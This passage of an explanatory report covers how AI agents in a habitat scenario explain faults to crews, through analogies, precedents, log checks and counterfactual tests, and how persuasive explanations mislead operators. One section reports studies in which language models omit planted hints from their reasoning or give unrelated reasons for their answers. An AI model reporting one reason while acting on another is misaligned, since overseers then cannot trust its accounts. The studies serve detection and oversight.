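In the scrubber case, suppose the stuck valve is the one that opens A's bed to the vacuum outside, which draws out the trapped gas. The agent plans to spend the six hours freeing the valve and emptying the bed. Heating the bed would empty it faster, but B is using most of the power. The relation to grasp is that A cannot trap more gas until the bed is empty, and the stuck valve is keeping it full.

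Readers can check the analogy against NASA's description of the Carbon Dioxide Removal Assembly on the space station. Its beds contain zeolite, a porous mineral that traps carbon dioxide. While one bed collects the gas, the assembly heats another to about 200°C and opens it to vacuum. The two swap roles after about two and a half hours. Zeolite takes up water even more readily than carbon dioxide, so the air passes through a drying bed first.

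| Sponge | Bed | Match? | What an operator might wrongly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soaks up no more once it is full | Traps no more gas once it is full | Yes | |
| Works again after somebody wrings it out | Works again after the scrubber empties it | Yes | |
| Wringing takes seconds | Emptying takes hours | No | Restart A as soon as the valve moves |
| Wringing needs no power | Heating the bed needs a lot | No | Switch on the heater while B is on high |
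| Soaking up water is its job | Water takes up room meant for carbon dioxide | No | Let damp air into the bed |
| Drips when it is full | Gives no visible sign when it is full | No | Assume A is working because nothing looks wrong |

The false inference about time is the most dangerous one that morning. An operator who sees the valve move might restart A with its bed still full, return B to its normal setting and let the exercise sessions go ahead. The agent projected a peak of 4.3 mmHg for exercise with B on high, so with B on normal and A trapping almost nothing, the level would go higher still. The agent could say:

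> The bed in A is like a sponge, and I can't wring it out while the valve is stuck. Unlike a sponge, it takes hours to empty, so please don't restart A as soon as the valve moves.

Correcting the inference about damp air could wait for a training session, because nobody is about to change the humidity. If a dryer failed, that inference would become the most urgent one to correct.

Listing the mismatches may also lead designers to a better analogy. A wet towel on a heated rail holds a limited amount of water, takes hours to dry, and dries faster with the heat on. It illustrates the same relation as the sponge without suggesting that emptying is quick or that heating takes no energy. The mismatch about water remains, because towels are also made to soak up water.

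Either analogy explains how the bed works, but the agent used neither in its planning. The operator still needs to know the reason the agent recorded, which is that a valve has probably stuck.

### Past incidents as analogies

An agent can also explain a fault by comparing it with an earlier one, as in "This looks like the fault on day 12." Both faults occurred on the same machine, so they share many attributes as well as relations. Gentner calls this literal similarity. Such cases are easy to find, but they have so much in common that it is hard to tell which similarities matter.

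People also tend to recall cases that resemble the current one on the surface. Gentner's overview describes an experiment in which people had to argue for a course of action in a scenario that paralleled a popular film they had seen. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film as an analogy, compared with 30% when it did not. Experts are better than novices at recalling cases that share only relations with the current one. An agent that searches its log for the most similar alarm could, like a novice, choose one that is similar only on the surface.

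Suppose A's output dropped on day 12 because of a clogged filter, and B's output dropped on day 31 because of a stuck valve.

| | Day 12 | Day 31 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubber | A | B | A |
| Alarm | Output below expected range | Output below expected range | Output below expected range |
| Airflow | Down by a third | Normal | Normal |
| Pressure while emptying the bed | Fell as usual | Stayed high | Stayed high |
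| Cause | Clogged filter, found on inspection | Stuck valve, found on inspection | Not yet confirmed |

Day 12 involves the same scrubber, but the readings relevant to the cause match day 31. An operator who hears only "like day 12" may spend half an hour cleaning a filter that was never blocked. Day 31 is better evidence, but it doesn't prove the cause, because a failed pressure sensor could also produce a high reading.

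Showing the cases side by side also matters because people read more into an example than it contains. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how non-specialists use explanations from AI systems, participants used similar examples to check a system's decisions. They compared the examples and made up their own account of how the system had decided, which the examples did not show. *EUCA* recommends letting people compare the cases feature by feature.

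According to *Explanation Ontology* (2020), which classifies types of explanation, a case-based explanation needs a similar earlier case with its own explanation. For a crew, somebody should have confirmed that earlier explanation. If the crew restarted scrubber A on day 12 and the alarm stopped, "clogged filter" is only a guess, and repeating it today would make it sound like a finding. The crew should also ask whether anybody has replaced parts since, and whether the old remedy is possible now. If the remedy on day 31 was to run both scrubbers hard while the habitat had spare power, repeating it today would overload the supply.

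Citing a single precedent can also leave out others that support a different conclusion. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, notes that listing several close cases and their outcomes gives people an idea of how reliable a prediction is. If the log contains five earlier alarms like today's, three caused by stuck valves and two by failed sensors, the agent should tell the crew about all five. A useful measure of similarity has to give more weight to the features that matter, and people won't accept a precedent if they can't see why the system treats it as similar.

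Hüllermeier's own proposal is to compare differences between cases. Suppose a program rates academic journals, and an editor asks why hers got a B instead of an A. The program finds journals a and c, both rated A, and journal b, rated B. If a differs from b in much the same way as c differs from her journal, d, the comparison shows her what kind of difference costs a journal its A. For a feature scaled from 0 to 1, the strength of the match is

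v = 1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)|

provided both differences have the same sign. Otherwise it is 0. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6 for the first pair and 0.8 and 0.5 for the second, both differences are 0.3 and the match is perfect. If d were 0.7 instead, v would fall to 0.8. The program then averages v over all the features.

Such an answer could help an operator who asks why the agent postponed exercise today but not on day 20. The agent would look for an earlier pair of days that differed in the same way, perhaps in how much power was available. Hüllermeier illustrates the method with data on 172 mathematics journals. This example shows that a program can find such comparisons, but it does not show that people understand them.

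### Tests with AI explanations

Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, tested a related method on people. They wanted to explain a program that scores how far apart two sentences are in meaning. For a pair of sentences x, their method searches a dataset for k other pairs, z₁ to zₖ, that minimise

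Σ (δ(zᵢ) − δ(x))² + λ₁ Σ G(zᵢ, x) − λ₂ ΣΣ d(zᵢ, zⱼ)²

Here δ is the program's score. The first term favours pairs that the program scores like x. In the second term, G is small when the two sentences in zᵢ are related in the same way as those in x. The third term favours variety, and d measures how different the chosen pairs are from each other. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. In one input pair, both sentences made the same statement about foreign logging and fishing companies, but one also mentioned a "dolphin scheme". The method matched this pair with two sentences about Singapore's trade, one of which added that Singapore is a small city-state. The analogy suggests that the extra context is the difference between the input sentences.

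Forty-one people, most with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics, used explanations from five methods to predict whether the program would call two sentences similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. They answered 30 questions about ten pairs. Their predictions were significantly more accurate with the analogies than with any of three simpler methods. They were also slightly more accurate with the analogies than with the team's own method of highlighting important words, but that difference was not significant. In their comments, some participants liked having a range of examples, while others preferred the brevity of the highlighted words.

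Predicting what a system will do is a good test of a mental model, but participants saw the program's scores for the analogous pairs and could have done well by copying them. Ramamurthy and colleagues report additional evidence that people used their own judgement. Participants also didn't have to decide whether the program was right.

The analogies in that study came from data that the program had scored, so they revealed something about its behaviour. Analogies from everyday life have no such link to the program. He, Balayn and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, including Ujwal Gadiraju, studied this kind in *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (2022). They asked 100 online workers without specialist knowledge to write a total of 600 analogies for explanations of AI predictions. In the researchers' own example, a system diagnoses prostate cancer from certain gland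 shapes in a tissue sample, and the analogy is "like recognizing a unicorn due to the horn on its head".

Raters then scored the analogies on qualities such as how well the relations matched, how familiar the source was, and how easily someone could misread the analogy. Every quality rated on a scale correlated significantly with how helpful the raters found the analogy. There were only five raters, all colleagues at the university, according to the group's *Analogy-based explanation evaluation dataset for HCOMP 2022 paper*. They judged whether an analogy seemed helpful, but nobody used one to make a decision.

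*Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (2024) tested whether analogies help people accept an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In the study, 280 people without medical training tried to identify skin cancer with help from an imperfect AI system. Five groups received different types of explanation. The researchers expected analogies to help, but found no significant improvement in how appropriately people relied on the system or how well they understood it. Analogies that people could call up on demand seemed to make their reliance somewhat less appropriate. The analogies did not significantly increase mental effort or slow people down.

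The most effective explanation in the study gave only the medical half of the analogy, without the everyday comparison. People who saw it were less likely to reject good advice but more likely to accept bad advice. Participants' comments suggested that their intuition and how plausible they found an analogy influenced whether they followed the system's advice.

Structure mapping offers one possible reason for the null result. The unicorn analogy conveys only one relation, that one sign reliably indicates one thing. It doesn't explain why the shape of a gland should indicate cancer, or when the sign might mislead. A unicorn's horn is also a perfect sign by definition, so the comparison may make the diagnosis sound more certain than it is. The sponge analogy might work better because it has a causal chain that an operator can reason with, but the Delft experiment didn't test analogies about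 how a machine works.

Language models can now write analogies without online workers or templates. Researchers divide the task into finding a source, matching its parts with those of the target, and writing the explanation. In some tests the model chooses from a list of candidate sources, and in others it has to come up with its own, as an agent explaining a new fault would.

The evidence on how well language models reason by analogy is mixed. Gentner's overview cites one study in which GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy problems, and another in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than people on problems outside their training data. Far stronger models have since replaced both, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. Solving a set problem also doesn't show that a model can tell where its own analogy fails. Until tests measure that ability, it would be safer to have a language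 model draft analogies before a mission and an engineer who knows the scrubber check them.

### Objections, and the case for several analogies

In *Analogy Considered Harmful* (1982), Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran objected to using analogies to teach people about computers. Teachers often compared a computer's files to papers in a filing cabinet. Halasz and Moran argued that computers differ too much from familiar things for this to work, because beginners who reasoned from the cabinet would reach false conclusions or miss abilities that no cabinet has. They recommended teaching a simple abstract model of the system instead. They accepted a passing comparison to make a single point, as long as learners weren't expected to reason from it.

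For the scrubber, the abstract model fits in one sentence: "The bed fills with carbon dioxide, and then it needs hours of vacuum, or less time with heat, before it can trap any more." That is hardly longer than the sponge analogy with its warning, and it leads to fewer false inferences. The Delft result gives the objection some support, since the medical statement did better without the everyday comparison. An analogy is easier to justify when the plain statement would take several minutes or use terms the operator doesn't know.

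Drawing on their work with medical students, Rand Spiro, Paul Feltovich and colleagues argued in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (1989) that an analogy could help a beginner and later hold her back, because she keeps the simple picture after she needs a more accurate one. A common analogy compares the tiny projections that pull inside a muscle fibre to the oars of a rowing crew. It conveys the repeated pulling but wrongly suggests that the projections all pull at the same time, as rowers do.

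Their remedy was to teach several analogies, each chosen to correct errors or fill gaps in another. The student also has to learn which analogy to use for which question.

A crew could learn about the scrubber in the same way:

- The towel on the heated rail teaches that the bed fills up and takes time or heat to empty.
- A bus corrects what the towel suggests about water. Carbon dioxide and water compete for the same seats, and water tends to get there first, so damp air leaves carbon dioxide standing.
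- The earlier comparison with a bridge that has one lane closed covers the two scrubbers together.

The bus analogy also has a flaw, which the towel analogy corrects. Passengers get off by themselves at their stops, while the trapped gas mostly stays until the scrubber drives it out.

The drawback of this remedy is that three analogies take more time and attention to learn than one, and an operator under pressure may pick the wrong one. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 43% of students found the solution without a hint when they had memorised only the fortress story, compared with 20% when they had memorised two other stories as well. The difference was not significant (p = 0.10), and the extra stories had nothing to do with the puzzle, so this is only weak evidence that several comparisons might interfere with each other.

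The best time to teach the set of analogies is therefore during training before the mission, with practice questions that make the crew choose between them. During a fault, the agent can then mention only the analogy that fits: "Think of the towel. A won't be dry until 15:12."

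## Checking an explanation against what the agent did

How closely someone can check an agent's explanation, whether it is a story or an analogy, depends on what the agent leaves behind. A planner leaves a record, a learned policy leaves readings and scores, and a language model leaves its own text.

### A planner's record and its errors

Planners give a checker the most evidence. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reviews agents that log their beliefs, goals and intentions, as the vehicles in the Glaykos missions did. When somebody asks about an action, a program searches the log for the beliefs and goals behind it, but still has to choose which to report. If an agent opens a window, for example, the explanation could cite its belief that someone was outside or its goal of seeing who was there. A checker could look up either one in the log.

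But the planner's model can be wrong. If the habitat agent's model overstates how much carbon dioxide scrubber B removes, the projected peak of 3.4 mmHg is too low. Comparing the explanation with the log won't reveal the error, because both come from the same model, so the crew would need to compare the projection with carbon dioxide measurements from the air.

Sado and colleagues describe an agent called ARTUE that makes such comparisons throughout a task. When an observation differs from the plan's prediction, ARTUE looks for a hidden fact that would explain the difference, then decides whether it needs new goals. The difference can also come from a flawed model or a mistaken perception. Suppose carbon dioxide in the habitat reaches 3.7 mmHg. B may be weaker than the model assumes, the sensor may have drifted, or someone may be exercising. All three fit the reading, so the agent's explanation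 is a guess until the crew tests it.

### Rationales for a learned policy

For a learned policy, a designer has to add the reasons afterwards, and one early method copied the way people explain themselves. In *Rationalization*, Harrison and Ehsan (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a person had performed it, and treated the task as translating the agent's data into English. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained such a translator on the speech of people playing *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river.

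Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move while they explained it aloud. Software transcribed their words, and the players could correct the transcript. The sessions produced more than 2,000 explained moves. A neural network then learned to turn the layout of the board, the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives into a sentence. For one move, it produced "I moved right to be more centered" and a statement that this left more time to react to cars.

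The network's input doesn't show how the policy chose the move. Suppose one policy moves right to avoid a truck, and another always moves right from that square. In the same situation, the network gives both the same explanation. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales do not necessarily reveal how an agent made its decision. They accepted this in exchange for speed and plain language, and suggest adding more technical explanations when people need them.

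In the first test, 128 people rated the generated rationales well above randomly chosen ones, but below the best human ones. In the second, 65 people compared two versions of the generator. One used only the squares near the frog, which were enough for a policy to play well, and the other used the whole board. When asked which version made them more confident in the agent, 48 chose the whole-board version and 15 chose the other. But the whole-board version could mention objects that were missing from the input of a policy with the narrower view. The moves in both tests came from human players, so the ratings measure how plausible the rationales sounded, not whether they matched any agent's reasons.

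A checker can still test such a rationale by changing the situation. If the frog supposedly moved right to avoid a truck, she can remove the truck in a simulator and run the policy again. If the frog still moves right, the truck was probably not the reason.

### What language models leave out

Language models learn to explain themselves largely from the way people explain things. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of its computation estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and together they produce 95. But when someone asks how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human writing but had to find its own way of doing the sums. Because the school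 method would also have produced 95, the correct answer gives a reader no reason to doubt the explanation.

The researchers found the mismatch by tracing activity inside the model. They can also test a suspected step by changing it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and its answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model was using the state as an intermediate step. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work, so a crew could not use it during a fault.

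Most researchers use an easier test: they plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models tended to follow the pattern on new questions, but in writing they justified their answers on other grounds. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so longer explanations aren't necessarily more complete.

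In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90% and had little to do with model size. The overall acknowledgment rate was 79% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 36% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer.

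These percentages depend heavily on the method. Judging the same cases differently raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%, and the rate for one model from 68% to 99%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A developer who quotes a single faithfulness score for an agent should therefore also describe the hints and how the cases were judged.

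An operator may also see only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint. Of 10,506 cases, 55% had such words in the reasoning but not in the answer, 32% had them in both, 12% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer. Word matching is a crude measure, because "source" or "pattern" can appear for other reasons. The questions also required only a choice between options, so some answers may have left out the hint to be brief. Even so, anyone checking an agent should have access to its reasoning as well as its reply.

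Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models directly for their reasons. They used 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a reason for leaving out that item into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were plausible, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups, while others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. The item's appearance rate fell from more than 99% of lists to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of reason. This shows that the written reasoning can affect the answer. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing.

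| Model | Gave the inserted reason, if extreme | Gave the inserted reason, if plausible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 14% |

The other replies often gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as covering a range of fields. Hao and colleagues used a strict definition of disclosure, so they treat these rates as lower bounds. They also seem to have asked the question about all 30,000 answers, including those that had listed the item and so had no omission to explain. This would lower the rates most for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the item in 44% of its lists after a plausible reason. Even so, the gap is wide enough that asking an agent afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the reasoning it wrote at the time. That reasoning is not proof either, since models can sometimes write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else.

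The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Other language models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. If a₀ is their accuracy without it and a₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

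gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

An increase in accuracy from 70% to 79% is 30% of the possible improvement (0.09 / 0.30). Across 18 models, explanations produced gains of 11% to 37% on this measure. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about the model that outsiders lack.

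However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

People benefit from such explanations too, according to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. These results are compatible with the hint studies because an explanation can convey a model's usual criteria and still omit an unusual influence, such as a planted hint. An agent's account may therefore be a fair guide for a crew on a normal day but fail when the agent's input contains something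 unusual.

Developers do not have a settled test either. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Newer models have replaced many of the models in these studies, so the percentages show what can go wrong but may not apply to a current agent.

### What developers ask of their models

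Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how a model should explain itself. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to explore ideas in its reasoning before it answers, but the reasoning should lead into the answer and reflect what really drives Claude's behaviour. Claude may decline to share information about itself, but should not lie about itself or its reasoning.

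OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models not to mislead people, either with false statements or by deliberately withholding something that would materially change their understanding. It also asks models to be forthright about their confidence and their actions, especially actions the user would not expect.

By either standard, a model that acts on one reason and reports another has failed. The rules describe the developers' aims, and the experiments show that models do not always meet them. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that it does not show users the raw reasoning of some models, except perhaps as a summary. A crew using such a model can check the model's explanations only against any summary provided and the log of readings and commands.

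### Four checks

An engineer or a separate program can check an explanation in four ways:

1. Match each claim to a log entry.
2. Change the alleged cause and see whether the action changes.
3. Ask for a prediction and wait for the outcome.
4. Compare any simplified text with its source.

The checker splits the explanation into single statements and looks for a log entry that supports each one. A statement without a supporting entry may still be true, but the crew should treat it as unsupported. If the agent is a language model, its earlier text can show that it considered a reason, but the crew needs a sensor reading to confirm that the reason was true.

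Changing the alleged cause is the strongest of the four checks, and it needs a copy of the agent that can't affect the real equipment. In the scrubber case, suppose a language model puts the planner's record into words and tells the crew, "I moved the exercise sessions because the exercise machines would overload the power supply." This sounds reasonable, since B on high leaves only 100 W. An astronaut who believes it might do her session without the machines, which could push the carbon dioxide towards 4.3 mmHg. The checker runs the copy of the planner three times:

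| Change to the planner's input | Exercise sessions |
|---|---|
| None | Postponed |
| Exercise machines draw no power | Postponed |
| Carbon dioxide limit raised from 4.0 to 4.5 mmHg | Kept |

Removing the machines' demand for power does not restore the exercise sessions, but raising the limit does, so the explanation gave the wrong reason. A reader of the log would have suspected this too, since it shows that the planner rejected the plan with exercise because its peak was 4.3.

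This check can miss a real cause if there is more than one. If the machines had also needed more than 100 W, neither change alone would have restored the sessions, and the checker would have had to make both changes at once. A language-model agent may also give different commands in response to the same input, so the checker has to run it many times with and without the alleged cause and compare how often it takes the action. Hao and colleagues ran each request 100 times per condition.

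The checker can also ask the agent which change would have led it to act differently, then make that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if the change alters the model's decision. In the habitat, the agent might answer, "I would have kept the sessions with a limit of 4.5." The checker can then run the agent once more with that limit to see whether it keeps the sessions.

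For the prediction check, the agent has to make a specific prediction before the outcome is known. "Carbon dioxide will stay below 3.6 mmHg until 15:12" could prove wrong, but "the air should be fine" is too vague to test. The most useful predictions are those that differ between rival explanations. With A off and B on high, the agent would expect carbon dioxide to peak at 3.4 mmHg whether A's valve has stuck or its pressure sensor has failed, so a correct forecast doesn't help the crew tell which has happened. A second pressure gauge on A's bed would help, because it should read high only if the valve has stuck.

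### Checking a shortened account

Comparing a simplified text with its source matters most when a language model does the simplifying. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) used a language model small enough to run on one graphics card to simplify the contrastive narratives that ACXON builds from a robot's stored facts. They recorded 18 inspections in which the robot and a person checked trays of 12 computer-drive cases together. Comparing every pair of inspections gave 153 narratives at each level of detail. The researchers instructed the model to make each narrative shorter and easier to read while keeping its meaning.

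| Average result | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the original | 28 | 742 | 1,789 |
| Words after rewriting | 19 | 105 | 132 |
| Reading ease of the original (higher is easier) | 87 | 68 | 48 |
| Reading ease after rewriting | 86 | 81 | 85 |
| Similarity to the original, from 0 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

At the third level, the time needed to listen to an explanation fell from about 12 minutes to less than one. When the researchers asked for even shorter versions, the average length at that level fell to 61 words and the similarity to 0.71. One failed rewrite was 941 words long and harder to read than its source, with a reading-ease score of −147. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues recommend that users of the method inspect the explanations for themselves.

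They conclude that the rewrites preserve the meaning of the originals, but their measure of similarity cannot establish this. It counts how often each word appears in the two texts, leaving out very common words, and compares the counts:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the lists of word counts. Word order has no effect, so "Plan X costs 0 and Plan Y costs 3" and "Plan X costs 3 and Plan Y costs 0" get a perfect score of 1, although they favour different plans. If the list of common words includes "not", as many do, adding "not" to a statement won't change the score either. A low score can also be misleading, because a good summary may leave out most of the original words.

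A better check compares the facts in the rewrite with those in the original. In the example that Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues print, the original gives one plan's duration, number of tasks and cost as 28.20, 12 and 0, and the other's as 40.35, 18 and 3. All six numbers appear in the rewrite, attached to the right plans. A program could make the same comparison, because the original is a list of stored facts. It would reject any fact in the rewrite that isn't in the original, and list any that the rewrite omits so that a designer can judge whether the crew needs them. For the habitat agent, it should also check that the rewrite keeps the word "probably" when it mentions the stuck valve. A second language model could help extract the facts, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, so an ordinary program should check the numbers, names and hedges.

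In informal measurements, each explanation took 10 to 20 seconds to generate, not counting the time to check it. That may be too long to wait during a fault, so the agent could instead use fixed sentences that engineers have checked in advance and fill in the numbers from the log.

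## How a convincing explanation can mislead an operator

An operator has little reason to check an explanation that seems right to her. She may have misread a symbol, drawn a false inference from an analogy or received an unfaithful account of the agent's reasons. But even a faithful explanation in words she understands can convince her of something false, because people judge explanations partly by qualities that have little to do with truth, such as coherence and length.

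### Coherence

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, studied how jurors cope with evidence that arrives out of order and full of gaps. In their story model, jurors arrange the evidence into a story of causes and motives, fill the gaps from their own knowledge, and choose the verdict that best fits the story. Jurors accept a story if it is coherent, meaning complete, consistent and plausible, and are more confident in it if they can't think of another coherent story.

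To test this, Pennington and Hastie played a recorded summary of a real murder trial to 130 college students. The summary contained 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. Each side's statements came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in the order witnesses had given them at the trial. The table shows how many students chose a guilty verdict.

| | Defence in witness order | Defence in story order |
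|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 78% | 59% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 63% | 31% |

All the students heard the same 100 statements, so the order alone changed the conviction rate by up to 47 percentage points. The experiment shows that the same evidence persuades people more when it comes as a story. It doesn't show that story order made the students less accurate, because nobody could check their verdicts against the truth. An operator reading an agent's explanation is much like the students in the 78% group. The agent has arranged its own reasons into a story, while any readings that count against them are scattered through the log.

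A coherent story can also affect what people remember. In another study, Pennington and Hastie asked people which statements they had heard at a trial. People tended to say they had heard statements that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, including some that nobody had made. An operator who accepts the story of the stuck valve might later remember a pressure alarm that never sounded.

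In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference. The scrubber story is equally coherent whether its pressure reading came from a newly calibrated sensor or one that has been drifting for months. Four judges they observed on two of the same trials spent much more time on sources and inferences than jurors did. This suggests that training can help, but four judges are too few to be sure.

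### Detail

Each claim that an agent adds to a story gives the story another way to be wrong. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B) ≤ P(B)

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a broader event that includes it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland, and gave an average of 0.47%. Students likewise gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake (3.1%) than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America (2.2%).

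Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself, and the invasion may have reminded some of them of a route to the suspension that they had overlooked. In a test that avoids this objection, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second. In another group, where the age belonged to an unrelated man, only 29% made the error. The link between age and heart attacks therefore seems to account for much of the effect. Critics have argued that some people interpret the wording differently from the researchers, which would make part of the error a misunderstanding.

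Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students thought it more likely that a convicted smuggler had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee. Tversky and Kahneman found that an added cause or motive raises the judged probability when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have come to mind without a prompt. A good explanation from an agent often meets all three conditions.

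In the scrubber case, suppose the agent tells a relief operator that a valve in A has stuck, that the bed is full as a result, and that A will be repaired within six hours. The valve has a 0.67 chance of being stuck. If it is, say the bed has a 0.9 chance of being full because of it, and if both are true, the repair has a 0.8 chance of being finished in time. The chance that the whole story is true is

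0.67 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.48

An operator who averages the probabilities of the story's three parts would give the story a 0.79 chance of being true. If the agent adds that grit from a filter change jammed the valve, and that explanation is right half the time, the chance that the whole story is true halves to 0.24, although the story now sounds more complete.

The calculation also shows which part to check first. An independent test that raised the probability of a stuck valve to 0.97 would raise the probability that the whole story is true to 0.70, whereas a guarantee of an on-time repair would raise it only to 0.60. Shutting A down might be sensible for several other faults, so 0.48 isn't the probability that the agent was right to do it. It does mean the crew shouldn't rely on every part of the story when they plan the evening.

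### Empty reasons and long ones

A reason can persuade people even if it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. The person gave no reason, a real reason (being in a rush), or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". Psychologists call this last kind of reason placebic, after the placebo pill.

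| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pages to copy | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Twenty pages to copy | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a larger one, perhaps because people think harder when more is at stake. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea with software that recommended meals. They gave 30 people either no explanations, empty ones or real ones, and the people given empty explanations reported about as much trust as those given real ones. The study was small and measured only what people said about their trust. The habitat agent's equivalent would be "I took A offline because its condition required it." A busy operator might accept that, although it doesn't mention the valve.

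The length of an explanation has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a language model's answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They measured discrimination, the probability that a right answer gets a higher estimate than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own internal probabilities, but only about 0.6 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

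Some participants saw explanations of different lengths. The long ones typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were bare statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

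The models in this study are several generations old, and most participants knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions. Newer models are right more often, but the length effect comes from how people judge explanations, so there is no obvious reason for it to have disappeared. A crew member who knows the scrubbers may be less swayed by a long explanation than someone reading about an unfamiliar subject.

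### Do explanations cause overreliance?

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations often don't help people notice when an AI system is wrong, although designers hope they will. People received a system's advice on whether reviews were positive or negative and on questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right, so the explanations did not improve the combined performance of person and machine.

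Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of accepting the advice. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the mazes were hard, an explanation that showed the route reduced overreliance, because tracing a route takes less effort than finding one. On easy mazes it made little difference. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow or people could earn a larger bonus for being right.

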